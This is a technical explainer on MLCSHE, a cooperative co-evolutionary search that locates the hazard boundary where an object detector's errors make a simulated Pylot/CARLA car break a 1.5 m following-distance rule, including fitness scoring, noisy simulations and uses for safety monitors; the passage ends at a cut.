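# Co-evolving component behaviours and test scenarios to find the boundary of an unsafe region in simulation

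## When an error by a learned component becomes dangerous

A learned component is a trained model that works inside a larger control system, such as a neural network that picks out vehicles in a car's camera images or one that sets the steering angle. Such models make errors, most of which do no harm. Hazard boundary search is a form of simulation-based testing that aims to find when errors become dangerous. Engineers run the control system in a simulator and vary the circumstances and the component's errors. They look for the hazard boundary, which separates combinations that mostly end safely from those that break a safety rule more often than a chosen rate. Engineers can use this boundary in a safety monitor, which is software that watches the component during operation and triggers a fallback when danger is near.

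Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, proposed a method called MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope). It evolves two populations, one of test situations and one of component outputs, and rewards combinations that lie near the boundary of the unsafe region. They tried it on a simulated car.

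### A car that must keep its distance

Pylot, an open-source driving system, drives the car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller is all of Pylot, the whole decision-making system including its learned parts, and its modules run in sequence. The object detector, a deep neural network, takes images from the front camera and outputs a labelled rectangle, or bounding box, for each vehicle or pedestrian. A prediction module estimates where those objects will go next, a planning module computes a path around them, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

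The car's only requirement is to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. Sharifi and colleagues kept the distance that short because their scenarios include traffic lights, and ordinary queueing would have counted as a violation if the minimum were longer.

The same detector error can be harmless or cause a collision, depending on the scenario. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in front for one second while the car travels at 50 km/h. If that vehicle is 100 m ahead and moving at the same speed, the gap is still 100 m when the detector picks the vehicle up again. If the vehicle is instead stationary and 25 m ahead on a dry road, the car hits it. A hard stop from 50 km/h takes about 12 m, so a car that brakes at once has 13 m to spare, but a car that loses a second first covers 14 m and has only 11 m left in which to stop.

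Safety engineers have long drawn this distinction. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception, treats missing a vehicle close to the car as potentially hazardous and missing one far away as possibly benign. Distance is only a rule of thumb, though. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that whether a perception error is critical generally depends on the driving functions downstream of it. For example, if a detector labels an animal on the road as a pedestrian, the car still stops, as it would have with the correct label.

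The order of the errors matters as well as their number. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, where a tracker keeps a record of objects that the detector has recently found. The tracker drops the car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. By that rule, sixteen misses with one detection in the middle would leave the track intact, while fourteen in a row would end in a collision. An average error rate would wrongly rank the first sequence as more dangerous.

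Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how often module errors cause a run to fail, also using Pylot and CARLA. They took 100 runs that had gone normally and disturbed the output of one module at a time. For the detector, they resized or shifted the bounding boxes at random. About 3% of runs failed with the disturbance limited to 10%, 6% with a limit of 20%, and 19% with a limit of 50%. Errors further down the chain caused failures more often, with 45% of runs failing when the predicted paths of other road users were shifted by up to a metre. Random jitter is probably a mild test, since a detector that is wrong in the same direction for several seconds may do more damage than one whose errors partly cancel out.

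A model's error score also doesn't show which disturbances are most dangerous. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) ranked camera disturbances by the model error and by the driving failures they caused. The top five for model error and the top five for driving failures had no disturbances in common.

### What counts as safe or unsafe

Whether an error is dangerous therefore depends on the situation in which it occurs, so a scenario and a component behaviour must be judged together. A scenario is the settings of a simulated test, such as road, weather, traffic and starting positions. A component behaviour is the sequence of outputs that the learned component gives during one simulation, which for the detector is a stream of bounding boxes. Sharifi and colleagues call a pair of one scenario and one component behaviour a "complete solution".

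In their notation, a pair is a point (*u*, *B*), where *u* is the scenario and *B* is the component behaviour. Simulating the pair produces a series of snapshots of the world, *e*₁ to *e*_T. A function *f* measures how badly the series violates the requirement. The pair is unsafe if *f* exceeds a small tolerance ε, and safe otherwise. For the car in the example, the pair is unsafe if the gap falls below 1.5 m at any time step.

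The snapshots form a closed loop. At each step the simulator renders a camera image, the detector turns the image into bounding boxes, and the other modules turn the boxes into driving commands. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second (0.05 s at CARLA's default rate) and renders the next image from the car's new position. Each output therefore changes the next input. If the detector misses a vehicle and the car fails to slow down, the vehicle is larger in the next image than it would have been had the car slowed.

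Tests on recorded images lack this feedback. In such open-loop tests, a driving model never receives a view that its own plan produced, as *LaWanle* (2026) notes. With feedback, small errors in decisions can build on one another over time, which *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the reasons why offline scores mislead. But the car also replans at every step, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that replanning can compensate for a perception error. Only a full simulation shows whether errors build up or the car compensates for them.

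The loop also prevents a tester from freely choosing the detector's inputs, although a search can set its outputs. The scenario determines the first camera image, and every later image depends partly on what the detector has already output.

### Too many pairs to try

Sharifi and colleagues described a scenario with seven numbers or categories: the curve and length of the road, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. They described each object the detector reports with eleven more: its label, the times it appears and disappears, and the four coordinates of its bounding box at each of those times. They allowed up to two objects, so a scenario paired with a detector behaviour has 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 dimensions.

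Even a very coarse grid, with two values per dimension, has 2²⁹ (about 537 million) pairs. Simulations took around five minutes on average, so running them all one at a time would take about 5,100 years, and the grid would still be too coarse to describe a road well, let alone the boundary. Each search was therefore limited to 1,300 simulations, and the experiments still used more than 1,800 hours of computing.

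Simulation times vary with the scenario and the software. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes for its CARLA scenarios. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) needed about 30 seconds per test for short manoeuvres in CARLA, but about 320 seconds in BeamNG, another detailed simulator. Even at 30 seconds per test, the coarse grid would take five centuries.

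Simpler simulators run faster but are less accurate. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in simple and detailed simulators and found that the verdicts matched in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Most disagreements were scenarios that passed in the simple simulator but failed in the detailed one. Such errors hide failures from a boundary search, and they occur in the scenarios that matter most to it.

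### Mixed outcomes near the edge

The time that simulations take is more of an obstacle because one result often does not show whether similar pairs are safe. Sharifi and colleagues give two reasons why similar pairs can have different results. First, simulators include some randomness, such as the movement of pedestrians in CARLA. Second, other neural networks in the controller take the detector's outputs as inputs, and a non-linear network may respond to a slight change with a large one. Safe and unsafe pairs are therefore mixed together, so it makes more sense to estimate what share of the pairs in an area are unsafe than to look for a clean line between them.

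Later measurements suggest that chance plays a larger part than the wandering pedestrians alone would explain. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each without changing anything. In one scenario, the self-driving car met a red car at a four-way junction, and the reruns ended in four different ways: the two cars blocked each other, the self-driving car got through safely, it hit the red car, or it got stuck and then drove on into both the red car and a motorcyclist. The number of violations differed between reruns in 31.3% of the scenarios. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reported a share of 43.6% on a newer benchmark. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave different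 results between reruns.

Some of this randomness is deliberate, and a tester can switch it off by fixing a random seed, the number that starts a random sequence. CARLA introduced a mode that does this for traffic vehicles (*What better way to round off the year than with the release*, 2020). Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, trace the rest to tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic, event scheduling and the timing of parallel threads, which add up as a simulation proceeds. Chance and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found that under certain conditions road users in CARLA strayed up to 59 cm from their average path. When the required gap is 1.5 m, a deviation that large is enough to turn a narrow pass into a violation.

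Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving system from Pylot in their reruns, so their percentages do not carry over directly to the example. But in the example too, a single simulation near the boundary is weak evidence about the pair it tests, and even weaker evidence about neighbouring pairs.

### How an evolutionary search works

With a limit of 1,300 simulations in a space this large, the choice of which ones to run matters a great deal. An evolutionary algorithm uses the results so far to choose what to simulate next. It suits problems where one can score a candidate but has no formula for finding the best one.

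A search over scenarios alone starts with a population of, say, twenty scenarios with random settings. The algorithm simulates each one and computes its fitness, the number it uses to rank candidates. The fitness might be the smallest gap between the car and the vehicle in front during the simulation, with smaller gaps ranking higher. A plain pass or fail would be a poor guide, because most random scenarios pass and the algorithm could not distinguish a gap of 2 m from one of 40 m.

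The algorithm then selects parents. In the common tournament version, it draws a few scenarios at random and keeps the fittest as one parent, then repeats this to choose another. Crossover combines the parents, so a child might have the road of one and the weather of the other. Mutation makes small random changes to the child, perhaps a slightly later hour or a few more pedestrians, which introduces settings that neither parent had. The children, often together with the best of the previous generation, form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the search reaches its limit. In one experiment by Sorokin and colleagues, a population of twenty and a limit of three hours allowed about 360 detailed simulations, or eighteen generations.

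If the fitness function scores the smallest gap, the search drifts towards collisions. A score that favours pairs close to the hazard boundary would keep the search there instead, but it requires a way to measure closeness to a boundary whose position is unknown. Noise makes either search harder. Valle and colleagues cite experiments in which rerunning the same tests materially changed both the fitness values and the number of failures found, so a scenario can survive into the next generation because of one lucky run. An evolutionary algorithm also guarantees nothing about cases it has not tested.

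### Four ways to look for danger

Researchers have approached the problem in four main ways. Co-evolutionary boundary search, as in MLCSHE, looks for the boundary of the unsafe region by varying the component's outputs along with the scenario, while keeping the rest of the controller fixed. The other three approaches take the whole controller as given, including the detector. Falsification only needs to find a failure, so it varies the scenario until the car breaks a requirement. Boundary tracing looks for the boundary in the form of nearly identical inputs, of which one leads to acceptable behaviour and the other does not. Estimation and formal proof address the whole unsafe region, either by sampling to measure how likely an accident is or by calculating limits that the system provably cannot cross.

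## Evolving component outputs and scenarios as two cooperating populations

Engineers often retrain learned components. If a boundary is specific to one detector, retraining makes it out of date, and they have to repeat the whole search. Sharifi and colleagues avoid this by leaving the trained detector out of the simulation. In its place, MLCSHE's search chooses outputs and passes them to the rest of the controller. The resulting boundary separates safe outputs from unsafe ones in a given scenario, whichever model produces them, so engineers can use it to monitor the current detector and its successors.

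The method also requires neither the component's training data nor knowledge of how it works. It requires only a description of the form the outputs take, so it could apply to a perception, planning or control component with any kind of network inside. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the work on MLCSHE, notes that companies assembling such systems often have no access to the training data or internal details of components from outside suppliers.

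The boundary can still become outdated because it depends on every module that uses the detector's outputs. A new planner could move it even if the detector stayed the same. The search also tries errors that no real detector would make. Sharifi and colleagues consider this harmless because a monitor will never receive such errors in operation.

### Why the search chooses outputs but only records inputs

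Sharifi and colleagues define a component's behaviour as its inputs and outputs, but their search changes only the outputs, because the scenario and the car's movements determine the camera images. If the search also changed the images, it could pair a view of an empty road with a scenario in which a lorry stands 10 m ahead. MLCSHE therefore uses the images the simulator generates and stores them with the scenario and outputs. The stored images are useful later because a safety monitor has to recognise the circumstances in which certain outputs were dangerous.

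During a simulation, the car responds to the chosen outputs, but the outputs follow a fixed script regardless of what the car does. If the script has a vehicle's bounding box growing for four seconds, the box keeps growing even if the car has already stopped.

### Cooperation and competition between populations

MLCSHE evolves scenarios and component behaviours in two separate populations. Each scenario has 7 numbers and each behaviour has 22, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search would put all 29 into one individual. MLCSHE's approach is called cooperative co-evolution, in which several populations evolve separately but the algorithm scores their members by how well they do when joined together. Potter and De Jong proposed the first such algorithm in 1994. *A Survey on Cooperative Co-evolutionary Algorithms* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers the many later versions, which differ in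 how they divide the problem, choose partners and score individuals.

Evolving component outputs and scenarios in separate populations gives each population a smaller space to explore, but half a solution usually has no value by itself. Nadizar and Medvet (2023), in *On the Effects of Collaborators Selection and Aggregation in Cooperative Coevolution*, give the example of a robot whose body and brain evolve separately, although neither can attempt a task without the other. The algorithm therefore scores a scenario or a behaviour by combining it with one or more members of the other population, known as its collaborators. Because the collaborators change from one generation to the next, the ranking of two scenarios can change even when the scenarios do not.

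Populations can also compete. The classic example is *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). Hillis tried to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort any list of 16 items in as few steps as possible. With 65,536 networks and randomly sampled test lists, the best result took 65 steps. The search tended to settle on a reasonable network and stop improving. Most of the tests had also become too easy to distinguish good networks from mediocre ones.

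Hillis then let the tests evolve as a second population. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number that a network failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, and those networks became less common. The best network from this search took 61 steps, one more than the best designed by hand.

Competition worked because Hillis wanted good networks, and harder tests pushed them to improve. A boundary search has nothing comparable to improve. If MLCSHE rewarded scenarios for causing violations, the highest scores would go to scenarios in which the car gets too close whatever the detector reports, for example because it starts at speed a few metres behind a stationary lorry. Such scenarios lie deep inside the unsafe region. Rewarding the behaviours for keeping the car safe wouldn't bring the search back to the boundary, since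 no behaviour could prevent the violation. MLCSHE instead rewards both members of a pair for how close the pair lies to the boundary.

### Encoding a scenario and a behaviour

The number of settings in a scenario depends on how finely engineers want to control the simulator. CARLA, for example, has ten weather parameters but also offers presets such as "rainy sunset". Sharifi and colleagues used the presets, which reduces the weather to a single choice. Engineers can also fix some settings for the whole search to match the conditions the car is designed for. A search for motorway driving might hold the target speed at 90 km/h and leave out pedestrians, in which case the boundary applies only to those conditions.

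The encoding of a behaviour depends on the component. A network that sets the steering angle outputs one number at each time step, and an image classifier outputs a probability for each label. For the object detector, Sharifi and colleagues first searched over every bounding box at every time step, but the boxes moved at random. They then searched over only the first and last box of each object, which is why eleven numbers per object are enough. Specifying every box in a four-second track, with a new box every 0.05 s, would take more than 300 numbers.

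Linear interpolation fills in the boxes between the first and last. Suppose a vehicle's box is 40 pixels wide when it appears at 2 s and 200 pixels wide when it disappears at 6 s. At 4 s, halfway through, the interpolated box is 120 pixels wide. If the car were approaching a real vehicle at a steady speed, the vehicle would be only about 67 pixels wide then, because most of the growth comes at the end.

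The encoding also limits which errors the search can represent. Each object appears once and disappears once, so a single object can't describe a detector that loses a vehicle for a second and then finds it again. That would take two objects, one before the gap and one after it. Two is the maximum, so none would be left for any other vehicle or pedestrian. The search can't represent rapid flickering, with several gaps in a few seconds.

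### One cycle of the search

MLCSHE starts with ten random scenarios and ten random behaviours. It also keeps three archives, which it updates as it runs. One holds the scenarios that will serve as collaborators, another holds the behaviours that will serve as collaborators, and the third holds every pair the simulator has run.

The algorithm begins each cycle by pairing every scenario in the population with every behaviour in the behaviour archive, and every behaviour in the population with every scenario in the scenario archive. If an archive is too small to give each individual a minimum number of collaborators, the algorithm draws more at random from the rest of the corresponding population. A higher minimum gives a more reliable score but requires more simulations.

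The simulator then runs the new pairs and labels each one safe or unsafe. MLCSHE never runs the same pair twice, which saves time but means that each label comes from a single run, even though CARLA may give a different result if it ran the pair again.

Next, the algorithm calculates a fitness for every pair in the archive, old and new, by comparing the share of nearby pairs that are unsafe with the share that defines the boundary. Lower values are better. A pair's fitness can change in later generations because new simulations add neighbours. This step takes much less computation than a simulation, since the algorithm can reuse the distances between old pairs.

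A scenario or behaviour then takes the fitness of the best pair it has appeared in. If a scenario has been in three pairs with fitnesses of 0.62, 0.41 and 0.08, its fitness is 0.08.

The fittest individual in each population goes into that population's archive of collaborators. The algorithm then draws other individuals at random and adds those that differ enough from the ones already there, until the archive holds at most three. A more careful method, iCCEA, keeps a collaborator only if it changes how individuals in the other population rank, so the archive stays small without losing information. Sharifi and colleagues rejected methods like this because they need extra fitness evaluations, each of which could require another five-minute simulation.

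Archive members must differ by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharifi and colleagues measure the distance between two pairs by averaging the proportion of categorical settings that differ and the mean gap between the numerical settings as a fraction of their range. If the same formula applies to behaviours alone, two behaviours whose objects have the same labels would need numerical settings that differ by 80% of their range on average, which is very unlikely. If one of the two labels differs, an average gap of 30% is enough. The rule would then mostly ensure that the archive contains different mixtures of vehicles and pedestrians. It would do much less to vary timings and positions, although a late detection and a prompt one can have very different consequences.

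Each population then breeds separately. Tournament selection picks the parents. Scenarios and behaviours have no natural point at which to cut them in two, so crossover is uniform, meaning that a child takes each setting from one parent or the other at random. Mutation adds random noise to continuous settings and redraws categorical ones. A repair function corrects impossible children, such as a bounding box that extends beyond the 800-pixel width of the camera frame. The next population consists of the children and the archived collaborators. Because the collaborators are carried over unchanged, Sharifi and colleagues set the mutation rate to its maximum of 1.0 to keep enough novelty in the rest.

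After the last simulation, MLCSHE searches its archive of pairs and keeps those whose fitness is below a closeness threshold and that are far enough apart from one another. Cooperative co-evolution usually aims to return only the single best solution. Because MLCSHE selects from the archive, the result can include a pair from any generation, even if its scenario and behaviour disappeared from their populations long before the end.

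### How many generations 1,300 simulations allow

In the first generation, each archive contains its whole population, so every scenario is simulated with every behaviour. With ten of each, that makes 100 simulations, or about 8% of the 1,300. They take around four hours at five minutes each, with two running in parallel.

Later generations are cheaper. Sharifi and colleagues give the settings but no count of simulations per later generation, so the figures that follow are an estimate from those settings. They assume that each population stays at ten, made up of three archived members and seven children, and that three collaborators satisfy the required minimum:

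| Step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ten scenarios with three archived behaviours | 30 |
| Ten behaviours with three archived scenarios | 30 |
| Pairs of two archived members, which appear in both rows above | −9 |
| Different pairs | 51 |
| Pairs that the simulator may already have run | −0 to −9 |
| New simulations | 42 to 51 |

The second generation needs only 42 new simulations, because the first generation simulated every scenario with every behaviour and so already covered all nine pairs of archived members. In later generations, a scenario and a behaviour can enter the archives at the same time without having been simulated together, so some of the nine pairs may also need simulating. The remaining 1,200 simulations therefore allow about 24 to 29 further generations. If breeding instead produces ten children in addition to the three archived members, each generation needs 60 to 69 new simulations,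 which allows only 18 to 20 further generations.

On either assumption, the search tries around 200 different scenarios and 200 different behaviours. These could form 40,000 pairs, of which the simulator runs about 3%. A search with a single population could use the same budget to try up to 1,300 different scenarios, but with only one behaviour each. MLCSHE tests fewer scenarios, each with several behaviours, which makes sense if the danger depends on the combination. This choice also makes the results sensitive to which three collaborators are in the archive.

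### Why an average over collaborators can mislead the search

MLCSHE scores an individual by its best pair. An average over all its pairs might seem fairer, but it can steer the search away from the boundary. Take two scenarios. Scenario A is the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h with a stationary vehicle 25 m ahead. After the braking distance and the 1.5 m gap, 11.5 m remain, so the detector can be about 0.8 s late before the car breaks the rule. In scenario B, another vehicle cuts in close ahead, and violations are fairly common whatever the detector reports. The fitness values below are invented for illustration, and lower is better:

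| Scenario | Vehicle detected 0.8 s late | Vehicle detected 2 s late | Vehicle never detected | Average | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stationary vehicle 25 m ahead | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B: vehicle cuts in close ahead | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

If a pair counts as near the boundary when its fitness is below 0.1, only scenario A has such a pair. Ranking scenarios by average fitness still puts scenario B first, because scenario A's two deeply unsafe pairs outweigh its good one. Losing scenario A also harms the population of component behaviours. Without it, a detection that is 0.8 s late scores the same as one that is 2 s late, so selection no longer favours the behaviour that lay on the boundary.

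Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, gave this problem the name relative overgeneralisation. It is the tendency to favour individuals that do fairly well with many collaborators over individuals that do very well with the right one. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* sets out the model behind it, in which both populations are infinitely large and every individual meets every member of the other population. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the reward for joining scenario *i* with behaviour *j*, where higher is better, and let *y*ⱼ be the share of the behaviour population that consists of behaviour *j*. The fitness of scenario *i* is then its average reward:

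*u*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ

Scenarios with above-average fitness take up a larger share of the next generation. If the rewards form a broad, low hill and a narrow, high peak, most collaborators lie on or near the hill, so individuals that suit the hill get higher average rewards. The populations then gather on the hill and stop exploring the peak.

The remedy is to count only the best partnership:

*u*ᵢ = maxⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

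MLCSHE does the same with the minimum, since lower fitness is better. In *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Panait (2010) proved that cooperative co-evolution converges to the best solution if it has the right settings and enough resources, which answered doubts about whether it was suitable for optimisation. The proof uses the maximum with tournament selection and assumes a single best solution. A weaker version covers individuals evaluated with a limited number of random collaborators, and shows that using enough collaborators can make the chance of missing the best solution arbitrarily small.

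These proofs give a good reason to score individuals by their best pair, but they guarantee little about MLCSHE. They concern infinite populations that change through selection, without crossover or mutation. MLCSHE has ten individuals in each population, usually uses three collaborators, and searches for many pairs along a boundary instead of one best solution.

### How many collaborators, and the price of optimism

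The number of collaborators can strongly affect the result. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) reports experiments on a problem with a broad hill of height 950 and a narrow peak of height 1,050. Two populations each supplied one coordinate, and an individual's fitness was its best result with any collaborator. Every version of the algorithm had the same budget of 17,600 evaluations and ran 250 times. With one collaborator the average final result was 960, which suggests that only about one run in ten reached the peak. The average rose to 989 with two collaborators, 1,031 with five and 1,042 with ten.

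Using more collaborators also leaves fewer generations for the same budget, and the best results came from changing the number during the search. The average was 1,047 with ten collaborators for the first five rounds and two after that. Judging an individual's potential takes many partners early on, but extra partners add little once the other population has become more uniform. MLCSHE similarly uses ten collaborators in the first generation and at most three after that.

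Nadizar and Medvet compared ways of choosing and scoring collaborators on two toy problems and two practical ones (fitting formulas to data and evolving neural networks to classify data). They found that a few collaborators were generally enough, and that taking the best result often worked better than taking the median or the worst. Using more collaborators or deliberately choosing unfit ones did not make the evolved solutions generalise better. These findings support both of MLCSHE's choices, though none of the four problems involved a compute-heavy simulator with random outcomes.

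Scoring an individual by its best pair is risky when scores are noisy. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be too high, and an individual tested in more pairs has more chances of a lucky one. In MLCSHE, an archived scenario is paired with up to ten behaviours in a generation and a newly bred one with three, which can keep a mediocre scenario in the archive. MLCSHE partly protects against this by recalculating each pair's fitness every generation. Because that fitness depends on all the simulated pairs nearby, a lucky score can get worse as more pairs are simulated. The protection is weakest in the early generations, when most pairs have few neighbours.

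The same difficulty arises in multi-agent learning, where several programs learn to act together. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) presents an algorithm designed to overcome relative overgeneralisation while still performing well when rewards are random. These aims conflict because a learner that ignores its bad results can't easily tell a good choice from a lucky one.

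Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, studied a different form of optimism, in which each individual's score is a weighted sum of its results with its actual collaborators and with an ideal partner. They could calculate the ideal partner exactly in their test problem, but the right weight still depended strongly on the shape of the problem. They warned that weighting the ideal partner heavily may be unwise when the estimate of that partner is poor. MLCSHE has to estimate a scenario's ideal partner from a handful of behaviours, so an excellent scenario may never be paired with the behaviour that would show how good it is.

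The test problem in that study, the Maximum of Two Quadratics, has two inputs and two peaks. Sharifi and colleagues also used it to tune MLCSHE, along with OneMax, in which the aim is to turn every bit in a string into a one. They used these two benchmarks to choose the population size, the archive size, the mutation and crossover rates and the minimum distance between archive members, because simulations of the car were too slow for comparing alternatives. On the Maximum of Two Quadratics, filling the archive with the fittest individuals worked about as well as mixing the fittest with random ones, and they chose the mixture for its diversity. But both benchmarks have a single best answer, so a varied set of answers scores no higher. MLCSHE has to collect many different pairs, and settings that suit the benchmarks may not be the best for that.

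## Steering the search to the edge of failure

One simulation shows how severe the outcome is for a single pair of test scenario and component behaviour. The pair's distance from the hazard boundary also depends on the outcomes of similar pairs, so MLCSHE has to estimate it from many simulations.

### What the edge tells a monitor

In the earlier example, a car travels at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle 25 m ahead, and it keeps its 1.5 m gap if the detector picks up the vehicle within about 0.8 s. A search that rewarded the worst outcomes would soon find that the car crashes if the detector never reports the vehicle, and then that it also crashes if the detector is four or five seconds late. The later results add almost nothing to the first. Simulations at 0.7 s and 0.9 s are more useful because they show where the danger begins.

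A safety monitor needs this limit because it can act too early as well as too late. In the examples Sharifi and colleagues give, the fallback is either to hand over to a more trustworthy but less efficient component or to stop the car on the hard shoulder. A monitor that stopped the car at every missed frame would make the car useless, but one designed only from cases in which the detector found nothing at all could wait too long. Engineers can use the edge to work out how long a gap in detection the car can tolerate, then subtract the time the fallback needs. Sharifi and colleagues treat this lead time as a basic requirement for a monitor.

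Some violations deep in the unsafe region happen whatever the detector reports, so a monitor that watches the detector can't prevent them.

### What the edge leaves out

The main objection to searching the edge is that the most severe failures are in the core. A rough calculation for the same car, which needs 12 m to brake from 50 km/h, shows how much the outcomes differ:

| Detector delay | Outcome | Label |
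|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Stops 1.9 m short | Safe |
| 0.9 s | Stops 0.5 m short | Unsafe |
| 1.0 s | Hits the vehicle at about 14 km/h | Unsafe |
| 1.5 s | Hits the vehicle at about 40 km/h | Unsafe |
| 1.8 s or more | Hits the vehicle at 50 km/h | Unsafe |

The last crash has more than ten times the energy of the first, but MLCSHE gives both the same label as a stop 0.5 m short. The search uses the degree of violation, *f*, only to decide whether a pair is safe or unsafe. In a slow queue, a pair just past the boundary may end with a gap of 1.4 m, and a larger error may only dent a bumper. At 50 km/h, an extra 0.6 s turns a near miss into a serious crash. The faster scenario needs a much wider margin, but the boundary alone doesn't distinguish it from the slow queue.

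This is a good reason to measure severity as well, but it doesn't make the core a better target for designing a monitor, because the monitor has to act before the car reaches the edge either way. Engineers could change the requirement to "no collision above 30 km/h" and search for a second boundary further inside the unsafe region. If they had saved the smallest gap and the impact speed from each simulation, they could relabel the old runs without repeating them, though most of those runs would lie near the first boundary.

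Discarding the degree of violation also loses information about safe pairs, since a near miss counts the same as a wide safety margin. Sharifi kept the degree in later work on a monitor that forecasts a safety metric, such as how far a taxiing aircraft is from breaking a rule to stay within 5 m of the centreline.

### A region that is unsafe often enough

Because safe and unsafe pairs are mixed together, Sharifi and colleagues define an unsafe region by its share of unsafe pairs. A region *G* within the set *X* of all possible pairs is *p*_th-unsafe if its share of unsafe pairs is higher than the threshold probability *p*_th. For example, a pair drawn at random from a 5%-unsafe region has more than a 5% chance of violating the requirement. They leave the choice of *p*_th to an expert in the application and used 0.1 in their experiments.

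This definition alone doesn't give a region a unique edge. If every pair in a patch is unsafe, a region containing that patch can extend into safe surroundings and still be 10%-unsafe, as long as it is no more than ten times the size of the patch.

MLCSHE avoids this problem by examining an area of fixed size around each pair. The neighbourhood of a pair *x* is everything within a radius δ of it:

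*N*(*x*, δ) = {*x*′ ∈ *X* : dist(*x*, *x*′) ≤ δ}

If the share of unsafe pairs in the neighbourhood is well above *p*_th, *x* probably lies inside the unsafe region, and if it is well below, *x* probably lies outside. A share close to *p*_th means that *x* is near the boundary. Finding the boundary is therefore a form of level-set estimation, the problem of finding where an unknown function crosses a chosen value.

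The radius affects where the boundary falls, even when safe and unsafe pairs are cleanly separated. Suppose that only the detector's delay varies and that every delay above 0.8 s is unsafe. With a radius of 0.25 s, the neighbourhood of a 0.6 s delay runs from 0.35 s to 0.85 s. A tenth of it is unsafe, so the 10% boundary is at 0.6 s. With a radius of 0.1 s, the boundary moves to 0.72 s. A low *p*_th builds in a safety margin, and a larger radius widens it.

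### Estimating the unsafe share

No search can simulate every possible pair in a neighbourhood, so MLCSHE estimates the unsafe share from the pairs it has already simulated there. These neighbours include the pair being assessed. If *k* of the *n* neighbours were unsafe, the estimated share is *p̂* = *k*/*n*.

An estimate from a few simulations may be far from the true share, so MLCSHE also calculates a confidence interval. The simplest textbook interval is *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It fails when all the neighbours have the same label. With ten safe neighbours and no unsafe ones, it has zero width, as if ten simulations had proved that the whole neighbourhood was safe. MLCSHE uses the Wilson interval, which doesn't have this flaw:

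[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If all ten neighbours tested are safe, the Wilson interval for the unsafe fraction of the neighbourhood runs from 0 to 0.28, so more than a quarter of it could still be unsafe.

The estimated share combines two kinds of uncertainty. It would be 10% if one pair in ten always failed, and also if every pair failed in one run out of ten because of randomness in the simulator. A smaller neighbourhood could separate the failing pairs from the rest in the first case but not in the second. MLCSHE runs each pair only once, so it can't tell these cases apart.

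### From an interval to a fitness

Let *L* and *U* be the lower and upper ends of the interval. The fitness uses whichever end is further from *p*_th:

fitness = max(|*U* − *p*_th|, |*L* − *p*_th|) / max(*p*_th, 1 − *p*_th)

The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Sharifi and colleagues illustrate the formula with two pairs and a *p*_th of 0.05. The first pair has an estimated unsafe share of 0.1 ± 0.05. The further end of that interval, 0.15, is 0.10 away from *p*_th, and dividing by 0.95 gives a fitness of 0.105. The second pair has an estimated share of 0.5 ± 0.1. Its further end, 0.6, is 0.55 away, which gives a fitness of 0.579, so the first pair is closer to the boundary.

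Scoring each pair by the end of its interval further from *p*_th is conservative, because a pair scores well only if its whole interval is close to *p*_th. A pair with few neighbours has a wide interval, so it usually scores badly even if its estimated share is exactly *p*_th. With *p*_th at 0.1 and the closeness threshold, *t*_b, at 0.10, MLCSHE returns a pair only if its whole interval lies between 0.01 and 0.19.

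### How many neighbours a good score takes

The fitness combines closeness with certainty, so a pair can improve its score just by gaining neighbours. The figures in the rest of this discussion were calculated from the 2023 paper's formula, with *p*_th at 0.1 and 95% confidence, and do not come from the paper itself.

Two pairs can have the same estimated unsafe share but different fitness. Suppose the share is 10% for both. If the first pair has 20 neighbours, two of them unsafe, its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30 and its fitness is about 0.22. If the second has 100 neighbours, ten of them unsafe, its interval runs from 0.06 to 0.17 and its fitness is about 0.08. At a closeness threshold of 0.10, only the second pair counts as near the boundary.

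The number of neighbours required rises steeply as the threshold becomes stricter:

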